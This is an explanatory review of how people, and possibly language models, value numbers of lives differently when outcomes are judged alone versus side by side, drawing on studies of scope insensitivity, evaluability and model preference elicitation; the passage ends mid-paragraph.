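# Joint and separate evaluation of numbers of lives in language models

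## What are joint and separate evaluation?

In joint evaluation, a person sees two or more options together and can compare them. In separate evaluation, a person judges one option without seeing any others. Psychologists have studied the difference since the early 1990s, because people often value the same things differently in the two situations and sometimes even reverse their ranking. For example, the number of lives saved tends to affect people's judgments more when they see two numbers together than when they see only one.

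The distinction also applies to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose a model rates the outcome "100 lives saved" in one conversation and "10,000 lives saved" in another. Will the two ratings differ as much as they would if the model rated both outcomes in the same conversation? Researchers have direct evidence on this for sums of money, but for lives they still have to infer much of the answer from related cases.

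The answer matters in practice because models already judge many things one at a time. Developers often have one model grade another's work, and in *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) the judging model reads a question and a candidate answer and returns a single number. Researchers also try to find out what models value by asking them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500. They used the choices to compute utilities, numbers that represent how much a model values each outcome. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) does something similar with items such as "60 humans saved". Alexander and Kling (2026) stress in *Validity Without Ground Truth* that questions of this kind have no answer key. So if a model's ratings in isolation conflict with its ratings in comparison, researchers can't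 check which are correct, and anyone who reports "the model's values" has to say how they asked.

### Two second-hand dictionaries

The standard illustration comes from Hsee (1996), *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, which asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors looking for a used music dictionary, with between $10 and $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students, picked at random, read about both and named the most they would pay for each. The rest read that the shop had only one music dictionary and named the most they would pay for it.

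Students who saw both books offered more for the one with 20,000 entries, by a wide margin (t = 7.11, where t compares a difference with its sampling error). Among students who saw only one book, offers were higher for the like-new one with 10,000 entries, though this gap alone is weak evidence (t = 1.69, p = .1). The evidence that the gap changed between conditions is much stronger (t = 4.56), and Hsee's argument depends on that change. Nobody who priced a single book contradicted themselves, so the inconsistency appears only when the groups are compared, which is partly why it is easy to miss.

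Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 20,000 entries is a lot, while everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. The preference can flip because the dictionaries differ in two respects. "100 lives saved" and "10,000 lives saved" differ in only one, so hardly anyone would expect a flip. The effect to look for is a gap between them that shrinks when each outcome is evaluated alone.

### Evaluation mode and response format

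The evaluation mode is whether people judge options jointly or separately. The response format, which psychologists also call the "evaluation scale", is the kind of answer people are asked for, such as a rating, a sum of money, an allocation or a choice. The dictionary study varied only the mode, since every student named a price. Many other comparisons change both at once, which makes it harder to tell which change produced the result.

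*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment that Bazerman, Loewenstein and White published in 1992. Participants considered two ways of settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each side $500. When participants saw both settlements side by side and chose the more acceptable one, 75% picked the unequal settlement. When they rated the settlements one at a time on a scale, 71% rated the equal one higher. The difference could have come from seeing the second option or from the switch from choosing to rating.

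Hsee's hiring study removes that doubt, because students named a salary for a programmer in every condition. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. When students judged the candidates side by side, they gave the experienced one a higher salary, $33,200 against $31,200. Judged alone, the experienced candidate got $26,800 and the one with better grades got $32,700. Since the response format was the same, the mode of evaluation must have caused the reversal.

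The format of a question can also change a model's answers on its own. Alexander and Kling gave models a survey about water-quality policies and had them advise a household. Each prompt described only one policy. When asked to vote yes or no on a policy with a stated tax, Claude Haiku 4.5, an older Anthropic model, voted yes at $3,000 a year every time for a household earning $75,000. When asked for the highest tax worth paying, it gave median answers from $575 to $1,650, even though the household was richer. Rating one outcome and choosing between two differ in format as well as mode, so a mismatch between a model's ratings and its choices does not by itself show that comparison is responsible.

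### Scope sensitivity and the magnitude exponent

Scope sensitivity is how much a valuation rises with the quantity at stake, here the number of lives. A valuation curve plots the value given to an outcome against the quantity in it. Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich contrast two shapes of this curve in *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004). When people value by feeling, the curve is nearly a step, rising when the quantity goes from none to some but little after that. When they value by calculation, it climbs more steadily. A later abstract, *When Is More Better?*, lists separate evaluation among the conditions that make people insensitive to magnitude.

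A single number can summarise the shape. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how various gains and losses of money would feel, and fitted power curves to the ratings. Written for lives, the curve for a good outcome is

v = β × N^ρ

where N is the number of lives, v is the value, β sets the overall scale (it is the value of one life) and ρ is the magnitude exponent. With ρ = 1, value is proportional to the number of lives. With ρ near 0 the curve is almost flat, and at exactly 0 it is a step, since any positive number of lives gets the same value β.

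An invented example shows how much hangs on the exponent. Set β to 1 and compare 100 lives with 10,000.

| Exponent | Value of 100 lives | Value of 10,000 lives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 1.58 | 2.51 | 1.6 |

A hundredfold rise in lives always multiplies value by 100^ρ, whatever β is. At an exponent of 0.1, that is a factor of about 1.6, and doubling the value would take 1,024 times as many lives. Given the values of two numbers of lives, ρ equals log(v₂/v₁) divided by log(N₂/N₁). A model that rated 100 lives at 60 and 10,000 lives at 90 would have an exponent of roughly 0.09 between those two points.

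A low exponent may partly reflect the response format, because rating scales usually have a top. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model that rated saving 100 lives at 60 would have to rate saving 10,000 lives at 6,000 to stay in proportion. A model can also have a low exponent and still put the outcomes in the right order. Economists who study surveys use a scope test, which Alexander and Kling state as the requirement that a larger good be worth at least as much as a smaller one it contains. Ratings of 60 for 100 lives and 90 for 10,000 lives pass this test, so passing is very little evidence of whether a model values the larger number a hundred times as much as the smaller or one and a half times as much.

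### Putting outcomes in front of a language model

Hsee and colleagues point out that people who judge several options in turn may remember the earlier ones and compare, so purely separate evaluation needs different people for each option. They prefer to think of joint and separate evaluation as ends of a continuum.

A model is easier to reset. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who send text to Claude models, describes the interface as "stateless": the model receives only the history that the programmer sends with each request. If the programmer leaves the history out, the request is an independent prompt, which contains none of the model's earlier questions or answers. Researchers can therefore test one model in every condition of an experiment with no carry-over between conditions. The model still has whatever it learned in training, including any general sense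 of how large a disaster 10,000 deaths would be.

In consumer apps, opening a new chat does not guarantee an independent prompt. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on past chats when its memory feature is on. A temporary chat in the "Unpersonalized" setting comes closer to independence. An experimenter using Anthropic's interface would also need to leave off a trial feature that stores the conversation between requests.

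Researchers have four main ways of presenting outcomes to a model. The wording in the table is invented.

| Presentation | Example | Other outcomes in view | Response format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts | "Rate this outcome from 0 to 100: 10,000 lives saved." | None | One rating |
| Running history | The same question, after a record of the model's rating for 100 lives | Those already rated | One rating |
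| Single list | "Rate each outcome from 0 to 100: (1) 100 lives saved; (2) 10,000 lives saved." | All | A list of ratings |
| Forced choice | "Which do you prefer? A: 100 lives saved. B: 10,000 lives saved." | The one alternative | A letter |

Marks and Vollberg used the first three for their ratings of money. In their running history, each prompt began with the earlier questions and the model's answers, then asked the next question. This is a mixed condition, because the number of earlier ratings the model can compare against grows from none at the first question to dozens at the last. It is still useful because the model gives one rating at a time, as it does in independent prompts. The single list allows the fullest comparison but also changes the format, and Marks and Vollberg concede that writing out a column of numbers might by itself lead a model to spread them across the scale. The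 running history and the single list both also make the prompt longer.

Each of the study's simulated "participants" was a separate run of a model, with its own selection and order of questions. There were 30 for each model and condition. The spread among them measures how much one model's answers vary from run to run, which is different from the spread among 30 people.

When a model sees several numbers of lives in a list, its response to one may depend on the others. It might treat 10,000 lives one way next to 100 and another way next to a million. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a test for such effects in models that judge text. The judge sees answers A, B and C, then A, B and D, and the test checks whether its preference between A and B reverses. Because joint evaluation is always relative to the set of options shown, a report of joint ratings should specify that set.

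Mazeika and colleagues use forced choice. Their prompt describes two states of the world as Option A and Option B, asks which the model would prefer, and tells it to respond with only "A" or "B". This is joint evaluation even when each query is an independent prompt with no earlier queries in its history, because the model sees two outcomes at once. The answer also gives much less information than a rating. A model with an exponent of 0.1 and a model with an exponent of 1 would both pick 10,000 lives over 100, so a single choice shows which outcome a model prefers but not by how much. Only the pattern over many choices can show how strong the preference is.

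Factors unrelated to value also affect choices. A model may favour whichever option comes first, so Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and pool the answers. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), a study of forced choices on 18 dilemmas, excluded one model from its language comparison because that model's answers depended so heavily on the position of the options. For the eight remaining models, translating the dilemmas into English reversed between two and six preferences.

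Not all papers use "joint" and "separate" in the same way. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judging models, uses them to describe whether criteria such as truthfulness and safety, rather than options, are judged together or separately. It found that separate calls made twelve judges slightly less accurate, by 3.0 points on average, when they also had to give reasons. This finding therefore does not directly show whether a model gives enough weight to a larger number of lives.

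## What happens when people value lives alone and side by side?

Most of the human evidence comes from economists and psychologists. In a method called contingent valuation, economists ask people what they would pay for cleaner water or the rescue of wildlife, because governments sometimes need a money value for things that nobody sells. Psychologists ask people to give to charities or to rate aid projects. Very few of these experiments change both the number of lives and the evaluation mode while keeping everything else the same, and several of the best known are about animals, injuries or small risks of death.

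### Numbers judged alone

The most famous result comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). In the study, 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia wrote down how much they would pay, through higher prices, for wire nets to cover ponds of waste oil where migratory waterfowl die. Each shopper received one of three versions of the questionnaire at random, in which the nets would prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths.

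Average payments were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every version. The average was a tenth higher for a hundred times as many birds, which gives a magnitude exponent of 0.02. That increase may be due to chance, since answers within each version varied widely and the researchers found no significant difference between the three distributions.

Some of this flatness is unavoidable when people answer in money. Someone who offered $80 for 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 for 200,000 to stay in proportion, and few could afford that. But the typical offer stayed at $25 as the number of birds grew, though it had plenty of room to rise.

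There are other reasons for caution. Exxon paid for the research after its tanker, the Exxon Valdez, spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, when governments seemed likely to use such surveys to claim damages from the company. The team also dropped 29% of the answers, including refusals to name a figure and zeros from people who objected to the question. But Desvousges recalls in a later preface that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test, and a companion survey about preventing either small oil spills or all spills gave similar results.

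Popular accounts often pair the bird study with one on drinking water. *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks* (Carson and Mitchell, 2000) reports that people in the water study would pay $3.78 to prevent 0.04 deaths a year per 100,000 people and $15.23 to prevent 2.43. The second reduction is 61 times as large as the first, but popular accounts, which give the payments correctly, describe a 600-fold rise in risk. Carson and Mitchell's original 1986 report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, *Valuing Drinking Water Risk Reductions Using the Contingent Valuation Method*, also gives 0.04 for the lowest risk. Correcting the error raises the exponent relating payment to risk reduction from 0.22 to 0.34.

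The study took place in Herrin, an Illinois town of about 10,000 people, where chlorine in the water supply produced chemicals that slightly raise the risk of cancer. In a town that size, the smaller reduction would prevent one death every 250 years and the larger would prevent one about every four years. To make such risks meaningful, interviewers showed residents a ladder of familiar dangers and converted each risk into cigarettes. The larger reduction, 2.43, was like cutting a lifetime total of 65 cigarettes to 11.

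Carson and Mitchell asked each resident to value three risk reductions. They randomly assigned people to a set of three small reductions or a set of three larger ones, told them about all three, and asked the most their household would pay for each in higher yearly water bills.

| Set | Deaths prevented a year per 100,000 people | Average payment | Share paying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reductions | 0.04 | $3.78 | 87% |
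| Small reductions | 0.43 | $11.37 | 66% |
| Small reductions | 1.33 | $23.73 | 42% |
| Larger reductions | 2.43 | $15.23 | 58% |
| Larger reductions | 4.43 | $26.25 | 39% |
| Larger reductions | 8.93 | $44.27 | 20% |

The study is more useful than its reputation suggests because it contains both kinds of comparison. Comparing the two groups' answers comes close to separate evaluation. The exponent is 0.34 between the smallest reductions in the two sets, 0.36 between the middle ones, and 0.33 between the largest. Within a set, where the same people saw all three reductions, the curve is steeper, with an exponent of 0.52 across the set of smaller reductions and 0.82 across the set of larger ones.

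One group even offered more for a smaller reduction than another group did for a larger one. The first offered an average of $23.73 for a reduction of 1.33, the largest of its three, while the second offered an average of $15.23 for a reduction of 2.43, the smallest of its three. That gap on its own could be noise, but when Carson and Mitchell fitted a curve to all six averages, they found that a reduction's rank within its set affected payments even after accounting for its size. They suspect that residents who wanted the biggest programme strategically exaggerated what they would pay for it, but simply comparing the reductions within a set would produce the same pattern.

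Carson and Mitchell concluded that people do respond to the size of a risk, because the two groups' payments clearly differed. That is compatible with an exponent of about a third, since the residents passed the scope test even though their payments were far from proportional to the risk. How researchers present a risk also seems to matter a great deal. Carson and Mitchell cite an experiment by Corso, Hammitt and Graham with three visual aids for larger risks of death. With one aid, payments hardly responded to the size of the reduction, and with another they rose almost in proportion to it.

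### The same numbers side by side

Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study, later argued that tests like these are more demanding than shopping, since shoppers can usually see the alternatives. He cites work by Foster and Mourato in which people who chose among several options responded more to quantity than people in a parallel contingent-valuation survey. But to find out whether comparison causes the stronger response, researchers have to show the same quantities both alone and side by side.

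Hsee and colleagues tested this with polar bears in 2013. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) reports that people in their study who considered only one option were no more willing to donate to save 200 bears than to save 100. When people considered both options, their willingness to donate was almost twice as high for 200. This is about as close to proportional as any result in this literature, although the study tested only a doubling and asked about bears rather than people.

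*The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) provides the cleanest comparison for human lives. In its second experiment, Americans recruited online said how much they would hypothetically donate to made-up charities. Two of the charities each spent 5% of donations on administration, but one saved five lives per $1,000 and the other saved two.

People who saw only one charity offered an average of $284 to the one that saved five lives and $316 to the one that saved two. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .496). Only 56 people judged either charity alone, which is enough to rule out a difference close to 2.5-fold but not a modest one. People who saw both charities offered an average of $358 to the one that saved five lives and $60 to the one that saved two.

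That sixfold gap, for two and a half times as many lives, is more likely due to the response format than to comparison making people too sensitive. People who saw both charities could give at most $500 in total, so giving more to one could mean giving less to the other. Under that limit, a donor who only wants to save as many lives as possible should give everything to the better charity, even if it is only slightly better. The gap therefore shows that people noticed the difference and acted on it, but not how much more they value five lives than two.

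When people saw the charities side by side, the average donation to the least effective one also fell by $256, far more than the $74 rise for the better one. The shared budget can explain much of this difference, because people gave an average of $358 to the better charity, which left an average of at most $142 for the other.

Results were less encouraging in an experiment by Kogut and Ritov (2005), described by Erlandsson, in which people could help either one identified child in need or a group of identified children. People who read about only one project donated more if it helped the single child. When people evaluated both projects side by side, they gave equal amounts to each, but when they had to pick one, they picked the group more often.

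When people evaluated the two outcomes separately, the value they gave fell as the number of children rose. When they saw both and divided money between the projects, they split it evenly, and when they had to choose one, they preferred the larger number. The last two results both come from joint evaluation, so they differ because of the response format, since a forced choice doesn't let people treat the projects as equals. An even split implies an exponent of zero, so when people divided money, seeing the numbers side by side removed the preference for the single child but didn't make them value the larger group more.

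Other research has also found a falling curve. In *Scope insensitivity*, Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015) review evidence that people's compassion for children in need can decline as soon as there is more than one child. They describe the usual human response to numbers of lives with the power curve from the previous section, using an exponent between 0 and 1, and allow for a negative exponent when compassion falls as the number of lives grows.

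Erlandsson also cites Garinther and colleagues (2021), among others, as evidence that people who see projects together pay more attention to how much good each one does. That fits the examples of the polar bears and the two charities, but the claim doesn't specify how much more attention people pay.

### When the number competes with something else

Many of the most striking reversals involve a second attribute besides the number of lives saved. In their first experiment, Caviola and colleagues showed 94 people one or both of two charities. Charity A spent 60% of donations on administration and saved five lives per $1,000. Charity B had lower overheads but saved fewer than half as many lives for the same money. People who saw only one charity offered $156 if it was A and $254 if it was B, while people who saw both offered $310 to A and $102 to B.

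This is Hsee's dictionary result with lives in place of entries. But the reversal could mean that comparison made people care more about lives, less about overheads, or both. The second experiment suggests that people still gave some weight to overheads when comparing charities. Caviola and colleagues paired the charity that saved two lives with each of three charities that saved five. The charity that saved five received $358 when it spent 5% on administration, $294 when it spent 30% and $241 when it spent 90%.

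Erlandsson studied this kind of competition on a much larger scale, in ten studies with 9,187 participants. Participants read about medical projects that differed in one of seven ways, such as whether the patients were identified, whether they were children or adults, and whether treatment would start now or in a year. Some rated how attractive one project was and allocated resources to it. Others did the same for two projects side by side. A third group chose which of two projects to carry out.

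For each attribute, Erlandsson ran one version with equal numbers of people in the two groups and one with unequal numbers. In the study of age, for example, the equal version compared six children with six adults, and the unequal version compared four children with six adults. The results depended heavily on the attribute. When forced to choose, a majority picked the four children over the six adults. People also preferred saving fewer patients now to saving more in a year, but they did not prefer saving fewer identified patients to saving more unidentified ones.

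The unequal versions don't measure sensitivity to number. If people choose four children over six adults, they may care very little about two extra lives, or they may care a lot about them and even more about youth. A change in preference between separate and joint evaluation is also ambiguous, because comparing the projects can alter the weight people give to either number or age. The equal versions don't measure sensitivity to number either, because both projects save the same number of patients. Although the studies are large, nobody can derive a magnitude exponent for joint evaluation from them, because no pair of projects that participants saw together differed in number alone.

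Erlandsson does establish that the results of joint evaluation can depend on whether people are able to declare a tie. Ratings and allocations allow ties, and some preferences appear only when a tie is impossible. For instance, participants favoured projects that helped women over projects that helped men only when they had to choose.

People also respond to the share of people saved, which was the easiest of Erlandsson's seven attributes to evaluate alone. Saving six patients sounds like a success if there were six in total, but not if there were 100. Dickert and colleagues recount an experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) in which participants thought that saving 4,500 refugees would do more good in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000. The number saved was the same in both camps, so this is evidence that camp size affected people's answers when, on a simple count of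 lives, it shouldn't have. It is weaker evidence that people are insensitive to the number of lives, though it is sometimes cited for that.

### How much sensitivity comparison restores

Comparing benefits side by side usually leads people to favour the larger one, but seldom to value it in proportion to its size. The best evidence on how large this effect is comes from health research, where the quantity is a risk or the severity of an illness instead of a number of lives.

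Pinto-Prades, Robles-Zurita and colleagues describe two earlier studies in *Improving scope sensitivity in Contingent Valuation*. Lacey and colleagues (2006) had people rate a mild and a severe lung problem on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings were 21 points apart in separate evaluation and 54 points apart in joint evaluation. Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2011) found that people responded more to the size of a risk reduction in joint evaluation. Of those who saw two different reductions, however, 52.5% gave them the same value, and none valued the smaller one more highly.

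Pinto-Prades and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 2,016 adults in Spain. They asked how much people would pay for a safety device that would lower their risk of a particular road injury from 15 to 10 in 100,000 for a year. Half the participants priced a device for one injury, while the other half saw four injuries on a screen and then priced a device for each. The table shows average payments for the four injuries that both groups priced, after the researchers limited the most extreme answers.

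| Injury | Judged alone | Judged with three others |
|---|---|---|
| No hospital stay, full recovery in 3 to 4 months | €181 | €78 |
| Two weeks in hospital, full recovery in 18 months | €199 | €150 |
| Two weeks in hospital, permanent restrictions | €289 | €323 |
| Over four weeks in hospital, lifelong pain and major restrictions | €437 | €636 |

People valued avoiding the worst of these injuries 2.4 times as much as avoiding the mildest when they judged each injury alone, and about eight times as much when they judged the injuries together. Joint evaluation lowered payments for the mildest injury by more than half and raised payments for the worst by almost half. In separate evaluation, payments for the two mildest injuries did not differ significantly, although one of them involved two weeks in hospital and more than a year of recovery.

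Everyone had already ranked and rated four injuries before any question about money, so the separate condition was not completely separate. People in that condition still gave flatter answers. The study may therefore understate the gap between separate and joint evaluation.

There is no agreed measure of how much worse one injury is than another, so it is hard to say whether a ratio of eight is too low, too high or about right. But the joint answers varied with the other injuries in the set, which wouldn't happen if people had a stable sense of value. People valued the injury with two weeks in hospital and permanent restrictions at €227 when their set also included paralysis or amputation, as well as brain damage. People whose set contained neither valued it at €420, almost double.

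Ties were also common. In the pairs that Pinto-Prades and colleagues checked, at most 4% of people offered more to avoid the milder injury, but between a quarter and just over half offered the same amount for both. Even when the pair was the mildest injury and permanent brain damage, 26% offered the same amount. Some of these ties may have come from people who were unwilling to pay anything for such a device, but as a group the participants were much better at avoiding reversals than at offering different amounts for different injuries.

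### Asking first about one person

A simpler way to supply a comparison is to ask about one person before asking about a group. Hsee and colleagues introduced this method in 2013 and called it "unit asking". Some people say how much they would give to help one child and then how much they would give to help a whole class, while a control group answers only the second question. Unit asking is the closest human counterpart to the running history in the previous section, where a model sees its earlier rating before it gives the next one.

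In the original unit asking experiments, people who had first thought about one recipient gave more to the group. Karlsson and colleagues (2020) found the same with animals, but Maier and colleagues (2023) did not find consistent support for the method. In *The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity*, Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues (2023) tried to refine it but had difficulty.

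Across three studies, 3,442 people played the part of policymakers at an aid organisation. In the first study, everyone evaluated a project that would treat one child and three adults for a parasitic disease. Some had first evaluated a project in another village that would treat a single child, a single adult or three adults. These people were less motivated to help the group of four than those who evaluated only that project, although Moche and colleagues had expected them to be more motivated. In the second study, the first project would treat one patient and the next would treat 20, and evaluating the smaller project first again lowered people's motivation to help the group.

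In the third study, participants learned that a project would help a group of children, considered one child from that group, and then considered the whole group. This had the intended effect, at least on motivation, but asking first about a child from a different project still did not.

Judging one person first is therefore not enough to make people more sensitive to number. It seems to matter whether they see that person as part of the group they judge next. The instructions may have contributed, because all three studies told participants to evaluate each project independently, without comparing it with others. Participants who followed these instructions would have ignored the patient in the other village, but they had no reason to ignore a child who belonged to the project they were judging.

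## Why does comparison make a number count for more?

Researchers have several explanations for why people respond more to a number when they can compare it with another, and they have different implications for language models. One is that people underreact to a lone number because they can't tell whether it is large. If so, a model trained on thousands of disaster reports may underreact less. Another is that people's feelings don't grow with the number of victims, in which case it is less obvious why a model would show the pattern at all.

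### Not knowing what counts as large

The dictionary study was explained by the idea that a lone figure is hard to judge, which Hsee and colleagues developed into a theory of the valuation curve. They argue that the curve's shape in separate evaluation depends on what people know about the possible values. People who know only that more is better should rate every value as roughly neutral, which makes the curve flat. If they also know a neutral point, such as the average, they should rate everything above it as good and everything below it as bad, so the curve is close to a step. If they know the best and worst possible values, they can place any figure between the two, so the curve rises steadily.

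To test this, Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college from 0 ("extremely poor") to 10 ("extremely good"). Each student saw one score on an unfamiliar exam. Some also learned the average score, and others learned the best and worst scores.

| What students knew | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
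| The average (1,250) | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst (1,100) and best (1,400) | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Knowing the range made the gap between the lowest and highest scores about seven times as wide, even though nobody saw a second applicant. People therefore need some context to respond to a number, and a second option is only one way to provide it.

The same kind of information can remove a preference reversal. In another experiment, 202 students priced one or both of two CD players. One held 20 discs, and the other held 5 but had less distortion. Students who saw one player offered more for the 20-disc model ($256 versus $212), while those who saw both offered more for the 5-disc model ($228 versus $204). Other students, who were also told the usual range of distortion, offered more for the 5-disc model whether they saw one player or both.

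Hsee and colleagues point out that people can understand a unit without knowing how to evaluate an amount of it. A traveller knows what $50 is but may have no idea whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country. Numbers of lives can be hard to evaluate for the same reason, even though everyone knows what a life is. The obvious neutral point is saving nobody. If that is all people have to go on, the theory implies that the value they assign will jump when the number rises above zero and then barely increase, much like the payments in the bird study.

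### When less looks better

People who lack context for a number may use whatever comparison is available. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 69 students to imagine buying ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and the other put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, overfilling it. Students who saw only one serving offered $1.66 for the 8 ounces and $2.26 for the 7 ounces. Students who saw both offered $1.85 for the 8 ounces and $1.56 for the 7 ounces.

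In another experiment, 104 students priced sets of dinnerware. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces. The larger set had the same 24, plus 7 more intact pieces and 9 broken ones. Students who saw only one set offered $32.69 for the smaller and $23.25 for the larger, while students who saw both offered $29.70 for the smaller and $32.03 for the larger.

The dictionaries involved a trade-off, but here the larger option is better, since the buyer could throw the broken pieces away. Hsee argues that few people can judge 8 ounces of ice cream on its own, but anyone can see that a cup isn't full. He adds that people in the ice cream business, who know what 8 ounces is worth, might not show the effect.

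Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better"*, repeated three of Hsee's experiments with 403 people. In the third, participants judged how generous a friend was to give either a $45 scarf, near the top of a shop's price range for scarves, or a $55 coat, near the bottom of its range for coats. The table gives each effect size, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

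| Experiment | Evaluation mode | Option favoured | Hsee | Vonasch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and coat | Separate | Cheaper gift | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Ice cream | Separate | Smaller serving | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Dinnerware | Separate | Smaller set | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Ice cream | Joint | Larger serving | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Dinnerware | Joint | Larger set | 0.37 | 0.09 |

In the replication, people who evaluated only one option still valued the smaller one more, which was the surprising part of the original result. The expected part held up less well, since people who saw both sets of dinnerware had no clear preference for the larger one (95% interval −0.05 to 0.23). A member of the team suggested in a conference talk, SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), that Hsee's proposed mechanism may be wrong.

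That conclusion seems too strong for these figures. Seeing both sets still eliminated a sizeable preference for the smaller one, as the theory predicts, but it didn't produce a reliable preference for the larger one. Perhaps the broken crockery put people off even when they could count the intact pieces, or perhaps many offered the same price for both sets. Either way, the replication gives reason to doubt that comparison guarantees sensitivity to number.

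Comparison might also make a number count for more for a reason unrelated to how easy it is to judge. *Beyond Preference Reversal* (Li and Hsee, 2019) distinguishes evaluability from justifiability, which is whether people think an attribute should count. People can easily judge how full a cup is, even though fullness is a poor reason to pay more. The number of lives a charity saves is an excellent reason to donate, but it is hard to judge alone. Both explanations predict that lives will count for more in joint evaluation, so we can't use the charity experiments to distinguish them. A better test would use only separate evaluation. Telling people the usual range should make them more sensitive to a number they couldn't judge, while asking them to justify their answer should help more if they had neglected a number they believe should count.

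### Feelings that don't grow with the number

Another explanation is that people value lives by the feeling they get from imagining one victim, so a thousand victims produce much the same image as ten. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, compare this with perception, where a given change in a stimulus gets harder to notice as the stimulus gets stronger. They call the equivalent for lives "psychophysical numbing".

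*The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, by Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues, reviews evidence for this account, including the drop in compassion once there is more than one victim. It also cites Genevsky and colleagues, who found that people donated more after seeing photographs of orphans than after seeing silhouettes, and had more activity in a brain region associated with positive arousal. Summers and colleagues estimated a magnitude exponent of 0.32 for deaths in wars.

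These results make it plausible that feelings contribute to flat curves, but they don't by themselves explain why comparison makes the curves steeper. Explaining that requires a further assumption, such as that seeing two numbers prompts people to calculate. If people then combine the calculation with a feeling that has hardly changed, this could explain why those who see both numbers often put them in the right order without valuing them in proportion.

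### Comparison with remembered death tolls

Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed in 2009 that people have no built-in scale for deaths. Olivola explains in the British Academy Review (2010) that people compare a death toll with others they remember, and their reaction depends on its rank among them. A toll of 100 is more shocking to someone who remembers mostly smaller tolls than to someone who remembers mostly larger ones.

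This explains the flattening because small disasters are far more common than large ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that the share of remembered events with more than N deaths is 1/√N. The shock of a toll is then the share of events it exceeds:

shock(N) = 1 − 1/√N

Going from 10 deaths to 20 raises shock from 0.68 to 0.78, while going from 1,000 to 1,010 raises it by less than 0.0002. Both changes add ten deaths, but many remembered events fall between 10 and 20 deaths and almost none fall between 1,000 and 1,010.

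The theory also predicts that people who live where large disasters are common will distinguish better between large tolls. Olivola and Sagara surveyed people in four countries and found that sensitivity fell off more sharply in Japan and the United States than in India and Indonesia, where such disasters are more frequent. The countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best. The researchers also shifted people's choices between safe and risky options involving deaths by changing which death tolls those people had recently seen, which is more persuasive evidence.

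When two death tolls appear together, people can easily compare them. If people used only those two numbers and judged purely by rank, 200 deaths would seem worse than 100 by just as much as 10,000 would. Joint evaluation would then restore the correct order but give no sense of how much the tolls differ. In practice, people presumably also compare them with tolls they remember, which makes the prediction less extreme.

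### Uncertain judgment and default answers

People may also respond weakly to a number because they are unsure how much it should change their answer. Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Attenuation*, model this as a compromise between a noisy judgment and a default answer:

average answer = λ × best answer + (1 − λ) × default

λ = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²)

Here σ² is the noise in a person's judgment, and σ₀² is how uncertain the person was about the best answer before thinking about the problem. Noisier judgment lowers λ and pulls answers towards the default. If λ is a half and the default is $30, someone whose best answers to two questions are $10 and $50 will give $20 and $40 on average, which keeps the answers in the right order but halves the gap between them.

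Enke and colleagues tested the idea in about 30 experiments with 8,200 participants, who also reported how sure they were of each answer. In 93% of the experiments, less certain answers were less sensitive to the quantity that varied. On average, answers given with 50% uncertainty were a third less sensitive than answers given with no uncertainty. Raising the rewards tenfold in five of the experiments made no significant difference, which is evidence against laziness as the main cause.

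In one experiment, participants said how much the government should pay for a vaccine that would spare a given number of people, up to 100,000, from serious illness. On logarithmic scales, the researchers' fitted line has a slope of 1.05 for fully certain answers and 0.03 for fully uncertain ones. These slopes are roughly magnitude exponents, so valuations rose almost in proportion to the number of people spared when participants were certain of their answers, and hardly rose when they were uncertain.

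The researchers' measure of certainty may exaggerate this contrast. They asked how sure people were that the best amount lay within $2,500 of their answer. Someone who names $5 million will be less sure of this than someone who names $5,000, whatever they think about the value of health. Participants also answered for 11 different numbers in turn, so this was not purely separate evaluation.

If comparison reduces uncertainty, it should make people more responsive, and Enke and colleagues preregistered a test of this. Their plan, *Additional Information*, assigned 400 people to one of two tasks, with or without a comparison. In one task, people divided training time between two horses whose relative importance to the participants' earnings varied. In the other, people decided how much to save at various interest rates. The comparison groups first said what they would do at the lowest and highest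 values, and saw these answers again at each later decision.

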